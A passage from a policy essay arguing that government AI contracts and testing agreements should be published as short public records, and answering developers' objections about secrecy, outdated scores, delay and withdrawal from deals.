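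Companies have a good claim to protect their source code, model weights and plans for unreleased products, and may have a fair case for keeping some detailed prices private. They have a much weaker case for keeping secret the uses that a contract forbids, and OpenAI has already published its version of those. A poor score on a government test may embarrass a developer, but the government produced it with public money to decide what to buy.

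A developer can reasonably worry that readers will apply an old score to a newer and better model. The record should therefore give the version and the test date, and the company should have a chance to reply. GAO, for example, printed the developers' responses alongside its findings and agreed with some of their criticisms.

Delay is a more practical objection, because models change every few months and someone has to check each page for secrets. Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that "speed wins" in his January 2026 memo on AI strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote. A rule that let officials publish 30 days after signing wouldn't delay the start of any trial. Officials need most of the facts on the page anyway, such as what data the developer will get. If work has to wait until someone chooses a pass mark, the wait will improve the trial.

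Some companies may refuse to take part. A start-up with ten employees might drop out if it had to write long public reports, so the agency should fill in the record itself and ask the company only to check it for trade secrets. Large developers are unlikely to give up a major customer over a one-page record, especially if their competitors have to accept the same terms.

The objection is more serious for testing agreements, because the developer gets no payment and can withhold its next model. Publishing results only after the model's release would reduce that risk. The British institute has continued to get OpenAI's models after publishing unflattering findings about them. An agency that is paying has more power to insist on disclosure. If a developer refuses to make public which uses its contract forbids, the agency can buy from another company, as the Pentagon did when it disliked Anthropic's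 terms.
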